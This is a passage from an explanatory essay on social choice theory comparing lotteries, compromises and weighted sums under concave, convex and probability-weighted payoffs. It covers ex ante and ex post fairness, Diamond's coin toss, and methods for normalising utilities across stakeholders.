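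In larger groups, values like these favour a lottery, which can have several winners. Suppose ten stakeholders each need 30% of the budget. An equal split gives each of them 10%, which helps nobody. Drawing only one stakeholder gives each a 10% chance and leaves 70% of the money unspent. If the organisers also draw a second and a third, as in random serial dictatorship, each stakeholder's chance rises to 30%. A decision-maker who maximises the sum of utilities would also fund three of the ten, but would have no reason to prefer any particular three.

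Payoffs can also bend both ways. Return to the flatmates who disagree about the heating, and let their comfort follow a bell curve around the ideal temperature:

$$u(d) = e^{-d^2/2}$$

Here *d* is the distance in degrees from a flatmate's ideal temperature. Comfort is 0.61 at one degree, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. The curve is concave within one degree of the ideal and convex beyond it, so whether a compromise or a draw is better depends on how far apart the flatmates' ideals are.

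| Degrees between the two ideals | Each gets at the midpoint | Each expects from a fair draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The midpoint is better than a random draw up to a gap of about 2.2 degrees and worse beyond that. Stakeholders like these should therefore compromise over small differences and take turns or flip a coin over large ones. This is roughly the opposite of the common idea that serious conflicts are the ones that call for compromise.

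### People who overweight small chances

Everything above assumes that people value a lottery at its expected utility. Many do not. In cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed to describe how people actually choose, a person replaces each probability with a decision weight. For a lottery with a single prize, the prize's weight depends on its probability *q*:

$$w(q) = \frac{q^{\gamma}}{\left(q^{\gamma} + (1-q)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

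Tversky and Kahneman's best fit to their data was γ = 0.61. The table applies it to an equal draw.

| Stakeholders | Each one's chance | Weight they give it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 34% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% |
| 100 | 1% | 5.5% |

Phade and Anantharam (2018), in *Optimal Resource Allocation over Networks via Lottery-Based Mechanisms*, show how much this can matter when many users share a network. If all the users maximised expected utility and had concave payoffs, some fixed division of the capacity would be at least as good as any lottery. But suppose ten users with these decision weights share a link with a capacity of 10, and each values an amount *x* at $x^{0.88}$. That payoff is slightly concave, so the best fixed division gives everyone 1, for a total value of 10.

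Phade and Anantharam then give one randomly chosen user 9.79 and divide the rest among the other nine, who get about 0.02 each. The winner values the large share at 7.44. At its true probability of 10%, the large share would add 0.74 to each user's value for the lottery, but at a weight of 19% it adds 1.39. The small share adds a little more, so each user values the lottery at 1.42, and the total is 14.2.

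After the draw, the winner has 7.44 and the other nine have about 0.04 each, for a total of 7.8. Equal division would have given the users a certain total of 10, but before the draw they value the lottery at 14.2. A decision-maker who judges by how people value their prospects will hold the lottery, while one who judges by results will divide the link equally. The higher figure may not be an error, since someone can know that her chance is 10% and still enjoy the thought of winning. But a decision-maker acting for people's benefit needs a better reason than their enjoyment of the suspense to leave nine in ten of them with almost nothing.

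With two stakeholders, probability weighting favours the compromise instead. People treat a 50% chance as if it were 42%, so they prefer a compromise that each values at 0.45 to a coin toss, even though the coin toss would win at the true odds. This applies only if the values were measured without using gambles. If a person says the compromise is as good to her as a 45% chance of her favourite, she prefers a 50% chance of her favourite to the compromise, however she weights the two probabilities.

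### Dividing resources among values

The shape of each side's payoff determines how well splitting a budget works as a compromise. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines whether groups with different moral views can trade with one another so that each gets a future it thinks is nearly as good as possible.

In their hopeful case, the majority has common-sense values, which a flourishing civilisation in the Milky Way would satisfy almost completely, and the minority are total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible. The majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies within reach. Each gets almost everything it wants, while a fair draw would give each a 50% chance of that. A split beats the draw even if only one side has diminishing returns. If the first group's utility is the square root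 of its share and the second's equals its share, giving the first group 30% yields utilities of 0.55 and 0.70, both above the 0.5 that each would expect from a fair draw.

Values that a small, fixed amount of resources can satisfy are even easier to accommodate. For example, ten of twenty equally weighted groups might each need only 1% of all resources, while the other ten have different aims and linear payoffs. If one draw gave everything to a single group, each group would have a 5% chance of getting it. If the modest groups instead get their 1% each and the others split the rest equally, the modest groups are certain to get all they want. Each of the others gets 9% of the resources, which is worth more to them than a 5% chance of everything because their payoffs are linear.

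When both sides' values are linear in resources, this advantage disappears, because each side values half the galaxies for certain the same as a 50% chance of all of them. Compromise can still help if there is a "hybrid good", Moorhouse and MacAskill's term for something that serves two views with the same resources. For instance, if one group wants blissful lives and another wants wise ones, both might be happy with lives that are very blissful and very wise. If those lives achieve 80% of what each view could get from the same resources, devoting everything to them gives each side 80% of the value of its best outcome, compared with 50% from an even split or, on average, from a fair draw.

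Hybrid goods may be less common between people with similar values than between people with different ones. If two people both care about worship, but of different gods, the same act of worship can't satisfy both. Either might find it easier to make a deal with an environmentalist who has no interest in worship. Forethought concludes that large mutual gains are especially unlikely between views that are linear in resources and do not discount the future, because the best use of resources on each view is probably very specific.

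The essay also points out that the shape of someone's payoff can change as they get richer. It describes people with utility $f(x) + y$, where *x* is spending on themselves, with diminishing returns, and *y* is spending on a larger cause, with linear returns. If $f(x) = 20\sqrt{x}$, such a person spends the first 100 units on herself, since each adds more than one unit of utility, and the rest on her cause. Now suppose two such people, with different causes, control a common budget.

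| Common budget | Each gets from an even split | Each expects from a fair draw |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 141 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,100 | 500,050 |

The split is 41% better than the draw with a small budget, but only 0.01% better with a large one. People who expect to become much richer therefore have more to gain from compromising over resources now than from waiting until later, when the causes they disagree about take almost all of the money.

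When payoffs are convex, both sides prefer a fair draw to an even split. If each side's utility is the square of its share, an even split gives each a utility of 0.25, while a fair draw for the whole gives each an expected utility of 0.5. Forethought allows that such preferences exist, and suggests that in a very rich civilisation most resources would go to whichever preferences have the slowest diminishing returns, including linear and convex ones.

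Tomasik (2013) is more optimistic, arguing in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that groups competing for power may all expect to do better from a compromise than from fighting until one side takes everything. Part of that gain comes from avoiding the fight. Suppose two evenly matched groups have values that are linear in resources, with all the resources worth 1. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the resources, each group can expect 0.4 from it, so both would prefer an even split, worth 0.5. But a coin flip that both sides honour also avoids the fight and is also worth 0.5 to each, so this part of the gain is no reason to prefer compromise to a peaceful draw.

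### When a lottery stands for election

Economists and political scientists studied what happens when voters can choose a lottery more than fifty years ago. Zeckhauser (1969), in *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*, describes a club of 101 people who must pick one form of entertainment for everyone. Fifty are football fanatics, fifty love ballet, and one prefers musical comedy. The football and ballet fans each think the musical is only slightly better than the other group's favorite.

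If the club votes on two options at a time, the musical wins. The ballet fans and the one musical lover choose it over football, and the football fans and the musical lover choose it over ballet. But a coin flip between football and ballet would beat the musical by 100 votes to one. If the musical is worth 0.05 to each fan, the utilities sum to 6 for the musical and at least 50 for either of the others. A majority vote can therefore select a middle option that both a random draw and a blended objective would avoid.

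Zeckhauser's test for when this happens doesn't use distances, so it can be applied to options such as a musical and football, which have no measurable distance between them. He calls it "a bit farfetched" to interpret concavity as aversion to risk when the spacing of the options corresponds to no real scale. When the two extremes and the middle option have one supporter each, he scales utilities from 0 to 100 and adds the utilities that the two supporters of the extremes assign to the middle option. If the total is more than 100, no lottery on the extremes can defeat the middle option.

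Suppose the middle option is worth 70 to the person on the left and 60 to the person on the right. The first will accept a lottery only if it gives the left option at least a 70% chance, and the second only if it gives the right option at least a 60% chance, so no lottery satisfies both. If the values are 40 and 20, both will accept any lottery that gives the left option a chance between 40% and 80%. When the two values are equal, the middle option beats every lottery under the familiar condition that *c* exceeds 0.5. When they differ, a fair coin may be the wrong comparison. At 40 and 55, only one person prefers the middle option to a fair coin, but both would accept a lottery that gives the left option a 42% chance.

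If lotteries are on the ballot, a majority can always overturn them. Suppose the musical lover prefers football to ballet. Football then beats ballet by 51 to 50, and it beats the coin flip by the same margin for the same reason. But the musical beats football and the coin flip beats the musical, so football, the musical and the coin flip each lose to one of the others. Zeckhauser proved that no lottery can win a majority against every option and every other lottery. A club that wants to use a draw therefore has to adopt it as a rule before members compare it with particular alternatives.

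Shepsle (1972), in *The Strategy of Ambiguity*, applied the idea to election candidates who are vague about their plans, treating a vague position as a lottery over policies. An incumbent takes the median voter's position, and a challenger offers a lottery with the same average. Jensen (2007, not the Jensen of the inequality), in *Projection Effects and Strategic Ambiguity in Electoral Competition*, gives Shepsle's main result, which is that the challenger can win if a majority of voters are risk-loving over a range of policies around the median. Risk-loving voters have convex utility over those policies, so by Jensen's inequality they prefer a lottery over them to its average.

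Jensen relates that the political scientist Benjamin Page doubted that most voters love risk or that they perceive a vague promise as a set of definite probabilities. Callander and Wilson (2008), in *Context-Dependent Voting and Political Ambiguity*, say that the evidence goes against Shepsle's condition, since voters on average are somewhat averse to risk. Berinsky and Lewis (2007), in *An Estimate of Risk Aversion in the U.S. Electorate*, found less aversion than political scientists usually assume. The usual assumption is that a voter's loss grows with the square of the distance from their ideal, which is *p* = 2 in the example above, and voters did not appear to be that cautious. Lower aversion makes a compromise less valuable, since the midpoint is worth 0.75 to each side at *p* = 2 but only 0.56 at *p* = 1.2, barely more than a coin flip.

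The political scientists Conevska and Mutlu note that most models assume concave payoffs, often for convenience, and that there is little or no evidence for any one shape over the others. Kamada and Kojima (2014), in *Voter Preferences, Polarization, and Electoral Policies*, suggest that the right shape depends on the issue: concave payoffs are arguably justified for economic policy, but convex ones may be more appropriate for moral and religious questions. Someone who believes that a practice is murder may see little improvement in a law that permits half as much of it. If Kamada and Kojima are right, the halfway outcome is least attractive in conflicts over moral values, and estimates of voters' general attitudes to risk may overstate its appeal.

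## Whether to judge fairness before or after the draw

Whoever judges the outcome for the group can also have a curved payoff. A trustee may dislike inequality even if every stakeholder's own payoff is linear, and her verdict on a random draw then depends on whether she assesses inequality before or after the draw. Mongin and Pivato explain that both welfare criteria and the Pareto principle, which requires a society to respect unanimous preferences, have an *ex ante* version that concerns prospects and an *ex post* version that concerns results.

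### Diamond's coin toss

The standard example comes from Diamond's (1967) comment on Harsanyi's theorem, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. In Epstein and Segal's (1992) version, in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens. It can give the good to the first citizen, for payoffs of (1, 0), or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it, for payoffs of either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The payoffs add up to 1 in every case, so a government that maximises the sum has no reason to toss. Many people think it should toss, because that gives both citizens a chance.

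Diamond objected to applying the *independence axiom*, one of the axioms behind expected utility, to the group. The axiom implies that if (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, replacing one with the other inside a lottery doesn't change the lottery's value. The coin toss then has exactly the same value as giving the good to the first citizen. Someone can reject the axiom for the group and still accept that each citizen's own preferences obey it.

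Harsanyi was not persuaded. Segal summarises two of his replies in *Randomization and Fairness Axioms and Objections*. The first is that a lottery does not create equality, because one citizen still ends up with the good and the other with nothing. The second is that a lottery does not relieve the decision-maker of responsibility, because nobody can force her to follow the result.

The philosopher John Broome's account of fairness explains what the coin achieves despite the unequal result. On his view, a claim to a good is a duty owed to the person who has the claim, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two people have equal claims to one indivisible good, no allocation can satisfy both equally, but equal chances give each a kind of substitute satisfaction. This supports a draw between A and B if those are the only options. It doesn't favour the draw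 over C, which gives both stakeholders equal shares and not just equal chances. At *c* = 0.4, a supporter of the draw therefore has to appeal to its higher expected payoffs, not to Broome's kind of fairness.

Lotteries also prevent favouritism. Epstein and Segal recall an American case from 1841, in which a seaman, Holmes, had helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly to guard against "partiality and oppression". Even someone who cares only about results can accept that reason, because a crew that has to draw lots cannot choose to sacrifice the passengers it dislikes.

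### A rule that ranks the coin first

Epstein and Segal wanted a formal rule that agrees with Diamond. They keep expected utility for individuals and require the group to respect unanimous preferences, but replace the group's independence axiom with two conditions that apply when the group is indifferent between two lotteries.

- A mixture that gives the first lottery a probability of 1/3 and the second 2/3 is as good as one with those probabilities reversed, and likewise for any other pair of probabilities.
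- If one member prefers the first lottery and another prefers the second, a fair coin toss between them is better than either, which the independence axiom rules out.

They prove that a group with continuous preferences meets all these conditions exactly when it scores lotteries by a quadratic function of the members' expected utilities that rises with each of them and favours mixtures. For two people with positive utilities, a version that treats them alike is

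$$W = \lambda\,(U_1^2 + U_2^2) + 2\,U_1U_2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda < 1$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are expected utilities. At λ = 0 the formula ranks lotteries by the product of expected utilities, and as λ approaches 1 the ranking approaches that of the sum. At λ = 0.5, option A scores 0.5 and the fair draw between A and B scores 0.75. C scores 0.48 when *c* = 0.4 and 1.08 when *c* = 0.6, so a group that follows this rule still takes a good compromise when it has one.

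A group can also keep the weighted sum and count the procedure as part of what people get. If losing a fair toss is worth 0.1 to a citizen and losing by decree is worth 0, the toss totals 1.1 and wins. Borah (2019), in *Individual Sense of Justice and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer*, similarly treats the concern for fair procedure as part of people's own attitudes. *Social welfare functions and fairness* values allocation procedures themselves and obtains a weighted sum in which the utilities need not be linear in a procedure's probabilities. But if the citizens care only about who gets the good, the sum does not favour a toss.

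### Second tosses and accidents of birth

One objection to Diamond is that his government could never stop tossing the coin. If the coin lands in favour of the first citizen, the government again faces a choice between (1, 0) and a toss, and if the toss was better before, it should still be better.

Epstein and Segal answer that the first toss has changed the citizens' claims, and they give a numerical example. Two people share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, a first unit of money is worth 2, and a second adds 1. A government that maximises the product of expected utilities will toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each person's expected utility is then 7, so the product is 49.

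Suppose person 1 wins the health. The plan now gives the two people 12 and 2, a product of 24. Giving all the money to person 2 would instead give them 10 and 3, a product of 30. A government that started afresh would therefore break its promise to the winner. It can avoid this by continuing to count what each person would have had if the coin had landed the other way (2 for person 1 and 12 for person 2). The plan then scores (12 + 2) × (2 + 12) = 196 and the alternative scores (10 + 2) × (3 + 12) = 180, so the government keeps its promise. In Diamond's example, the same method gives a score of 1 for honouring the toss and 0.75 for tossing again.

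This makes the rule consistent over time, but it relies on chances that no longer exist. Someone who thinks a decision should depend only on what can still happen will see no reason to add the 12 that person 2 never received. Epstein and Segal reply that respecting a fair procedure means taking those past chances into account.

Harsanyi also asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than the "great biological lottery produced by nature". If a country must draft one of two men who differ only in eye colour, it could always draft the one with green eyes, since before birth either might have had them. Epstein and Segal accept that nature's lottery can be enough. If the country already thinks eye colour has settled who goes, the men no longer have equal claims and a coin toss would be a mistake. If it is still indifferent about which man to send, it should toss a coin. Their axioms require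 some randomness but do not specify when the lottery of life began or what it has already decided.

They also use the comparison to argue against the sum of utilities. Suppose surgeons could swap organs between people without risk or cost. When someone's kidney fails, society could leave that person with the bad kidney or force a randomly chosen citizen to trade a good kidney for it. Someone who adds up utilities has no preference between these policies, although most people would find the forced swap outrageous.

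### Two orders of calculation

Let *W* be a concave function that turns the stakeholders' payoffs into one score for the group. The *ex ante* method works out each person's expected payoff and then applies *W*. The *ex post* method applies *W* to each possible result and then takes the expected score. By Jensen's inequality,

$$E\big[W(u_1, u_2)\big] \le W\big(E[u_1],\, E[u_2]\big)$$

so a draw never scores higher *ex post* than *ex ante*.

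In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) train software agents to be fair to several users. They use the geometric mean, $W = \sqrt{u_1 u_2}$, to show how judging fairness before the draw (*ex ante*) differs from judging it afterwards (*ex post*). A coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives each user an expected payoff of 0.5, so it scores 0.5 *ex ante*. It scores 0 *ex post*, because one user always gets nothing. A sure payoff of (0.5 − *e*, 0.5 − *e*), where *e* is small, scores 0.5 − *e* by both methods, which is slightly below the coin toss *ex ante* and far above it *ex post*. Fan and colleagues choose the *ex post* method because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair every time it runs.

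The sure payoff is option C with *c* just below 0.5. How far *c* can fall before the draw scores higher depends on how strongly *W* penalises inequality.

| Score for the group | *Ex ante*, C beats the fair draw if *c* exceeds | *Ex post*, C beats the fair draw if *c* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the payoffs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\big((\sqrt{u_1}+\sqrt{u_2})/2\big)^2$ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Geometric mean | 0.5 | 0 |
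| Worst payoff | 0.5 | 0 |

At *c* = 0.4, every *ex ante* judge in the table chooses the draw, and every *ex post* judge with a curved *W* chooses the compromise, C. At *c* = 0.1, a judge who uses the geometric mean *ex post* still chooses C, although each stakeholder gives up four fifths of the payoff they could expect from the draw. Someone who finds that excessive would need to use a less curved *W* or give some weight to stakeholders' prospects before the draw.

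Repeating the draw removes most of the disagreement. If the group faces 100 equally important decisions whose payoffs add up, and draws separately for each, the geometric mean of the two stakeholders' average payoffs is about 0.497 in expectation, which is above 0.4 even *ex post*. With one draw for all 100 decisions, the geometric mean is still 0. The *ex post* objection therefore applies mainly to single draws with high stakes.

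A decision-maker who judges *ex post* has a harder job, though. Fan and colleagues describe an assistant that buys groceries for a household whose members like different desserts. To choose this week's dessert fairly, the assistant has to remember who got their favourite in earlier weeks. Fan and colleagues also prove that no efficient method can always get arbitrarily close to the best policy for the expected geometric mean, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The best policy for the geometric mean of expected rewards, by contrast, can be computed efficiently.

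Some current work on algorithmic fairness judges fairness by each group's prospects. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, compare fixed cut-offs, such as approving every loan applicant above a certain score, with rules that raise the probability of approval smoothly as the score rises. They measure the range of good trade-offs between the lender's utility and fairness on a scale from 0 to 1. On test data from the lender Home Credit, with one rule for all groups, randomising raised this figure from 0.01 to 0.30 when unfairness meant a gap between the groups' expected utilities. The figure stayed at 0.85 when fairness meant the expected utility of the worst-off group. Neither measure reflects luck within a group, where one applicant may get a loan while another with the same score does not.

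### Myerson's timing result

A group that cares about equality may also make different decisions depending on whether it decides before or after the uncertainty resolves. Suppose two farms share a truckload of water. One of them will have a drought, each is equally likely to be the dry one, and the whole load is worth 4 to the dry farm and 1 to the other. If the farms wait for the weather and then equalise their gains, the dry farm gets a fifth of the water and each gains 0.8. If they equalise their expected gains beforehand, they agree to send all the water to whichever farm is dry, and each expects to gain 2. A group that maximises the sum sends everything to the dry farm whether it decides before or after the weather is known.

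Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proves that utilitarian rules are the only Pareto-optimal rules with this immunity to timing. He formalizes the immunity as *linearity*, which requires, in effect, that everyone's expected payoffs be the same whether the decision is made early or late. A weaker condition, *concavity*, allows timing to matter but requires that nobody expects to lose from an early decision. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy concavity along with Pareto optimality and the condition that removing unchosen options does not change the choice.

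Someone who wants more equality than the sum provides therefore has to specify when to measure it. *Ex ante* judgment alone may not be the right answer, because *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities* (2004) proves that several reasonable assumptions about welfare under uncertainty rule it out. One way to combine the methods is to average their two scores. If each score is the geometric mean of people's utilities, the average is 0 for A, 0.25 for the fair draw, and 0.4 for C at *c* = 0.4. This agrees with Diamond that a coin toss is better than giving everything to one person, and with Harsanyi that the toss does not make the result equal. The group still has to justify giving the two scores equal weight.

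### Inequality that looks like risk

The literature sometimes uses the vocabulary of risk for inequality between people. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, define the *risk-adjusted welfare* of an option as

$$\text{mean utility} - \alpha \times \text{standard deviation of utility}$$

where both statistics are taken across the voters and α is at least 0. The "risk" is that of someone who does not know which voter she will be, like Harsanyi's impartial observer. It is not the chance in a draw. An option that gives half the voters 1 and the other half 0 for certain has a standard deviation of 0.5, although nobody faces any uncertainty. A coin toss that gives everyone 1 on heads and everyone 0 on tails exposes every voter to risk, but the standard deviation is 0 whichever way it lands.

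Choosing this measure leaves open whether to apply it to expected utilities before the draw or to the results after it. With α = 0.5, the fair draw between A and B scores 0.5 if judged before and 0.25 if judged after, so C at *c* = 0.4 loses to the draw in the first case and beats it in the second.

The measure can also penalise a gain that harms nobody. If 100 people all have 0 and one of them rises to 1, the mean rises by 0.01 and the standard deviation by about 0.1, so the score falls for any α above roughly 0.1. A group that uses this measure should check that its choice is Pareto optimal, because the formula does not guarantee it.

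Measuring inequality also takes more information than measuring the average. Ge and colleagues assume that each voter's utility is linear in an option's features and that the researchers can ask for any comparison. One comparison per voter is then enough to find the option with the highest average utility, but not to identify how utility is spread across voters. Two comparisons per voter are enough to identify the spread, because they show which preferences occur together in the same person. A single comparison is also enough if voters report whether their preference is strong.

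### People who weigh risks differently

These calculations use utilities that already include each person's attitude to risk. Nissan-Rozen's *Weighing and Aggregating Reasons under Uncertainty* examines what happens if people may instead weigh the same chances differently. In its main example, two patients face two equally likely states of the world. The table gives their payoffs in years of life, with patient 1 first.

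| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven plan | 0 and 27 | 70 and 27 |
| Even plan | 19 and 19 | 49 and 49 |

Patient 1 goes by her average number of years, so she prefers the uneven plan (35) to the even plan (34). Patient 2 is more cautious and weighs risk according to a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. He gives full weight to the 19 years that the even plan guarantees, but a weight of only 0.5² = 0.25 to the 50% chance of 30 more. This makes the even plan worth 26.5 years to him, less than the 27 that the uneven plan guarantees him. Both patients therefore prefer the uneven plan, even though the even plan produces more years in total on heads (38 against 27) and on tails (98 against 97), and always divides them equally.

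Three principles that look harmless thus contradict one another.

- **The Common Principle:** a plan that is certain to produce a larger and more equally distributed total is better.
- ***Ex ante* Pareto:** a plan that offers every person a better prospect is better.
- **Pluralism:** the weight a person gives to an outcome may differ from its probability.

Making patient 2 less cautious would not remove the conflict. Nissan-Rozen shows how to construct such a case whenever one person goes by the average and the other gives two equally likely states different weights, however small the difference.

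The easiest way out for supporters of a blended objective built on expected utilities is to give up Pluralism. They can count patient 2's caution as part of the value of his years. If 19 years are worth 19 to him and 49 are worth 49, his choice implies that 27 certain years are worth more than 34. The uneven plan's total on tails then exceeds 104, against 98 for the even plan, and the Common Principle no longer favours either. But someone who wants to measure benefits directly in years cannot do this. Without Pluralism, she would have to say that 50 more years for certain are no better than an even chance of 100 years or death tomorrow. Some philosophers also doubt that every reason for caution can be included in an outcome's value.

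Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue that people who judge by results should give up *ex ante* Pareto. They use a case like C at *c* = 0.49. Both stakeholders prefer the fair draw, but an egalitarian who knew how the coin would land would choose C either way, so Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think she should choose it without knowing. Nissan-Rozen's example extends the argument to people who care only about totals, since they too would choose the even plan if they knew the state. But he doubts that one can reject unanimity about prospects and keep it for outcomes that are certain. Nearly everything people distribute in practice is a prospect, since a new kidney may fail and a house may burn down.

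Supporters of the draw, and of bargaining with the draw as the fallback, appeal to what each stakeholder would accept. If they also let people weigh risks differently, they must give up the Common Principle. They can object that the principle leaves out patient 2's reasons for wanting a guaranteed 27 years, but then they must accept a plan that is certain to produce fewer years and divide them less equally. Two patients who have to reach an agreement themselves could reasonably accept that plan. A hospital choosing for them may want to overrule them, as a trustee might overrule Alice and Bob's bet on the colour of the cake. But these patients agree about the odds, so the hospital can't say that either has the facts wrong. It would have to say that the total, or its equal division, matters apart from what is good for each patient. Nissan-Rozen points out that this means giving up the Pareto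 principle even when nothing is uncertain.

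## When stakeholders' payoffs must be comparable

Stakeholders' utilities have no common unit, unlike the years of life a hospital might add up across two patients. Suppose option A gives stakeholder 1 a utility of 10 and stakeholder 2 a utility of 0, while option B gives them 0 and 1. A has the higher total, 10 to 1. If we multiply stakeholder 2's utilities by 20, B has the higher total, 20 to 10. Stakeholder 2 would make the same choices on either scale, so an observer can't tell from her behavior which scale is right. A random dictatorship selects each option with 50% probability in both cases.

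### What each method needs to know

| Method | Information it uses | Comparison between people |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | Each stakeholder's first choice | None |
| Checking that everyone prefers C to the draw | Each stakeholder's own cardinal scale | None |
| Nash bargaining | Each stakeholder's own cardinal scale and the fallback point | None |
| Maximising a weighted sum | Cardinal scales with a common unit | Sizes of gains and losses |
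| Helping the worst-off | Scales with common levels | Who is worse off |

A weighted sum requires stakeholders' utilities to have a common unit but not a common zero. Suppose C gives the two stakeholders (0.6, 0.6) and another option gives them (0.9, 0.5). The other option has the higher sum, 1.4 to 1.2, and adding 1 to all of stakeholder 2's utilities raises both sums by 1, so it still wins. A rule that maximises the lowest payoff would initially select C, whose lowest payoff is 0.6 rather than 0.5. After we add 1 to stakeholder 2's utilities, the lowest payoffs are 0.6 for C and 0.9 for the other option, so the same rule would select the other option.

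The worst-off rule only requires knowing who is worse off, not by how much, as long as the outcomes are certain. If we square everyone's utilities, C still has a higher worst payoff than an option that pays (0.9, 0.2). But C's sum, which was higher than the other option's before squaring (1.2 to 1.1), is lower afterwards (0.72 to 0.85).

In *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, Baccelli (2022) accepts that the claim that social choice requires comparisons of welfare is false when read narrowly, but defends a revised version on a broader reading.

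### When a group can do without the comparison

Let $g_i$ be what stakeholder $i$ gains, in their own units, if the group chooses C instead of the draw. The weighted sum then changes by

$$w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + \dots + w_n g_n$$

where the weights are positive and include whatever exchange rate the group uses between people's units. If nobody loses and somebody gains, this change is positive for every set of weights. If nobody gains and somebody loses, it is always negative. But if some stakeholders gain and others lose, a large enough weight on a gainer makes the change positive and a large enough weight on a loser makes it negative. The group therefore needs to compare people's utilities only when moving from the draw to the compromise helps some stakeholders and hurts others. No rescaling of anyone's utilities changes the sign of their $g_i$.

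Suppose C is worth 0.8 to stakeholder 1 and 0.4 to stakeholder 2, on the usual scale where each stakeholder's own favourite is worth 1 and the other's favourite is worth 0. Compared with a fair draw between the two favourites, C gives stakeholder 1 an expected gain of 0.3 and stakeholder 2 an expected loss of 0.1. C therefore has the higher total unless a unit of stakeholder 2's payoff counts for more than three times as much as a unit of stakeholder 1's.

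If the two stakeholders accept lotteries, they can improve on the draw without settling that exchange rate. A lottery with a 75% chance of C and a 25% chance of B is worth 0.6 to stakeholder 1 and 0.55 to stakeholder 2, so both prefer it to the draw. A lottery like this exists whenever C's two values add up to more than 1. If they add up to less than 1, both stakeholders prefer some lottery between A and B to C, as in Zeckhauser's test, so no weighted sum would select C. With two stakeholders and one compromise, the exchange rate therefore affects only how they share any gains over the draw. Nash bargaining is another way to set the shares.

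Once a group has made all the changes that everyone welcomes, it must compare its members' payoffs to go further. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, points out that any policy that redistributes by moving from one Pareto-optimal outcome to another implies some comparison between those who gain and those who lose. Some economists have responded by recommending only changes that harm nobody. Others use money as the common unit and let people bid for policies, but this favours the rich, to whom each dollar usually matters less.

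### Three substitutes for a real comparison

A group that wants to add up utilities can also choose the units by a formula, usually one that divides each person's utilities by a measure of their spread.

Suppose Ada and Ben inherit a lake house. Ada wants income from it, and Ben wants to keep using it. The table shows each person's utilities in their own arbitrary units, followed by the totals under three ways of scaling them.

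| Option | Ada | Ben | Total, scaled by range | Total, scaled by variance | Total, scaled by random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.34 | 2.0 |
| Rent out all year | 9 | 3 | 0.99 | 2.37 | 2.4 |
| Rent out in summer | 4 | 9 | 0.68 | 1.71 | 2.6 |
| Keep for themselves | 0 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 2.0 |
| Let it fall down | 0 | −22 | −0.69 | −1.89 | −4.4 |

*Range* scaling divides each person's utilities by the difference in utility between their best and worst options, which is 10 for Ada and 32 for Ben. Selling then wins by a small margin. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) shows that if people's preferences cover lotteries, a weakened version of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice leads only to this method.

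*Variance* scaling, used in Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting, divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which is 4.27 for Ada and 11.61 for Ben. This gives Ben's utilities slightly more weight than range scaling does, enough for year-round renting to win.

Stuart Armstrong proposes a third scale in *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, a post that uses random dictatorship to set the units of a blended objective. He divides each person's utilities by the gap between their best outcome and what they expect from the draw:

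$$\hat u_i = \frac{u_i}{u_i(\text{favourite}) - E_{\text{draw}}[u_i]}$$

A fair draw between selling the house and keeping it gives each sibling an expected payoff of 5. Each would get 10 from their favourite option, so both gaps are 5, and summer renting wins.

Neither sibling would choose the ruined house, but removing it from the list would lead all three methods to select the summer rental. Range and variance depend on every option on the list, however bad, which is also why a "doomsday" action could change the choices of Ecoffet and Lehman's agents. Armstrong had earlier preferred to divide by the gap between a person's best outcome and the average over all options, but duplicating an option changes that average. Neither duplicates nor options that are nobody's favourite affect the random draw.

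With two equally weighted stakeholders, Armstrong's scale always makes their favourites tie, as selling and keeping do here. If each person's own favourite is set at 1 and the other's at 0, a compromise wins when its two values add up to more than 1, the same condition as before. The method can also select a shared second choice, which a draw never can. In an example from the post's comments, *n* people each value their own favourite at 1, a common second choice at 0.5 and everything else at 0. After scaling, the second choice scores *n*/2 times as much as any favourite, so it wins whenever there are more than two people.

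Armstrong found a serious flaw in his method when weights are unequal. If two people want opposite things and have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the first expects 0.9 from the draw and has a gap of 0.1, while the second expects 0.1 and has a gap of 0.9. Dividing by the gaps multiplies the first person's utilities by 10 and the second's by about 1.1. Applying the weights again gives the first person 81 times the influence of the second, although the first person's weight is only nine times as large. A similar distortion occurs with equal weights if nine people roughly agree and a tenth does not.

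The method also lacks the draw's protection against lying. If Ada claims that summer renting is worth nothing to her, the total for summer renting falls to 1.8, year-round renting wins, and she gets 9 instead of 4. Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that variance scaling resists such lies in some circumstances, if the liar doesn't know what the others want, but siblings usually do know.

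### Who gains influence from each scale

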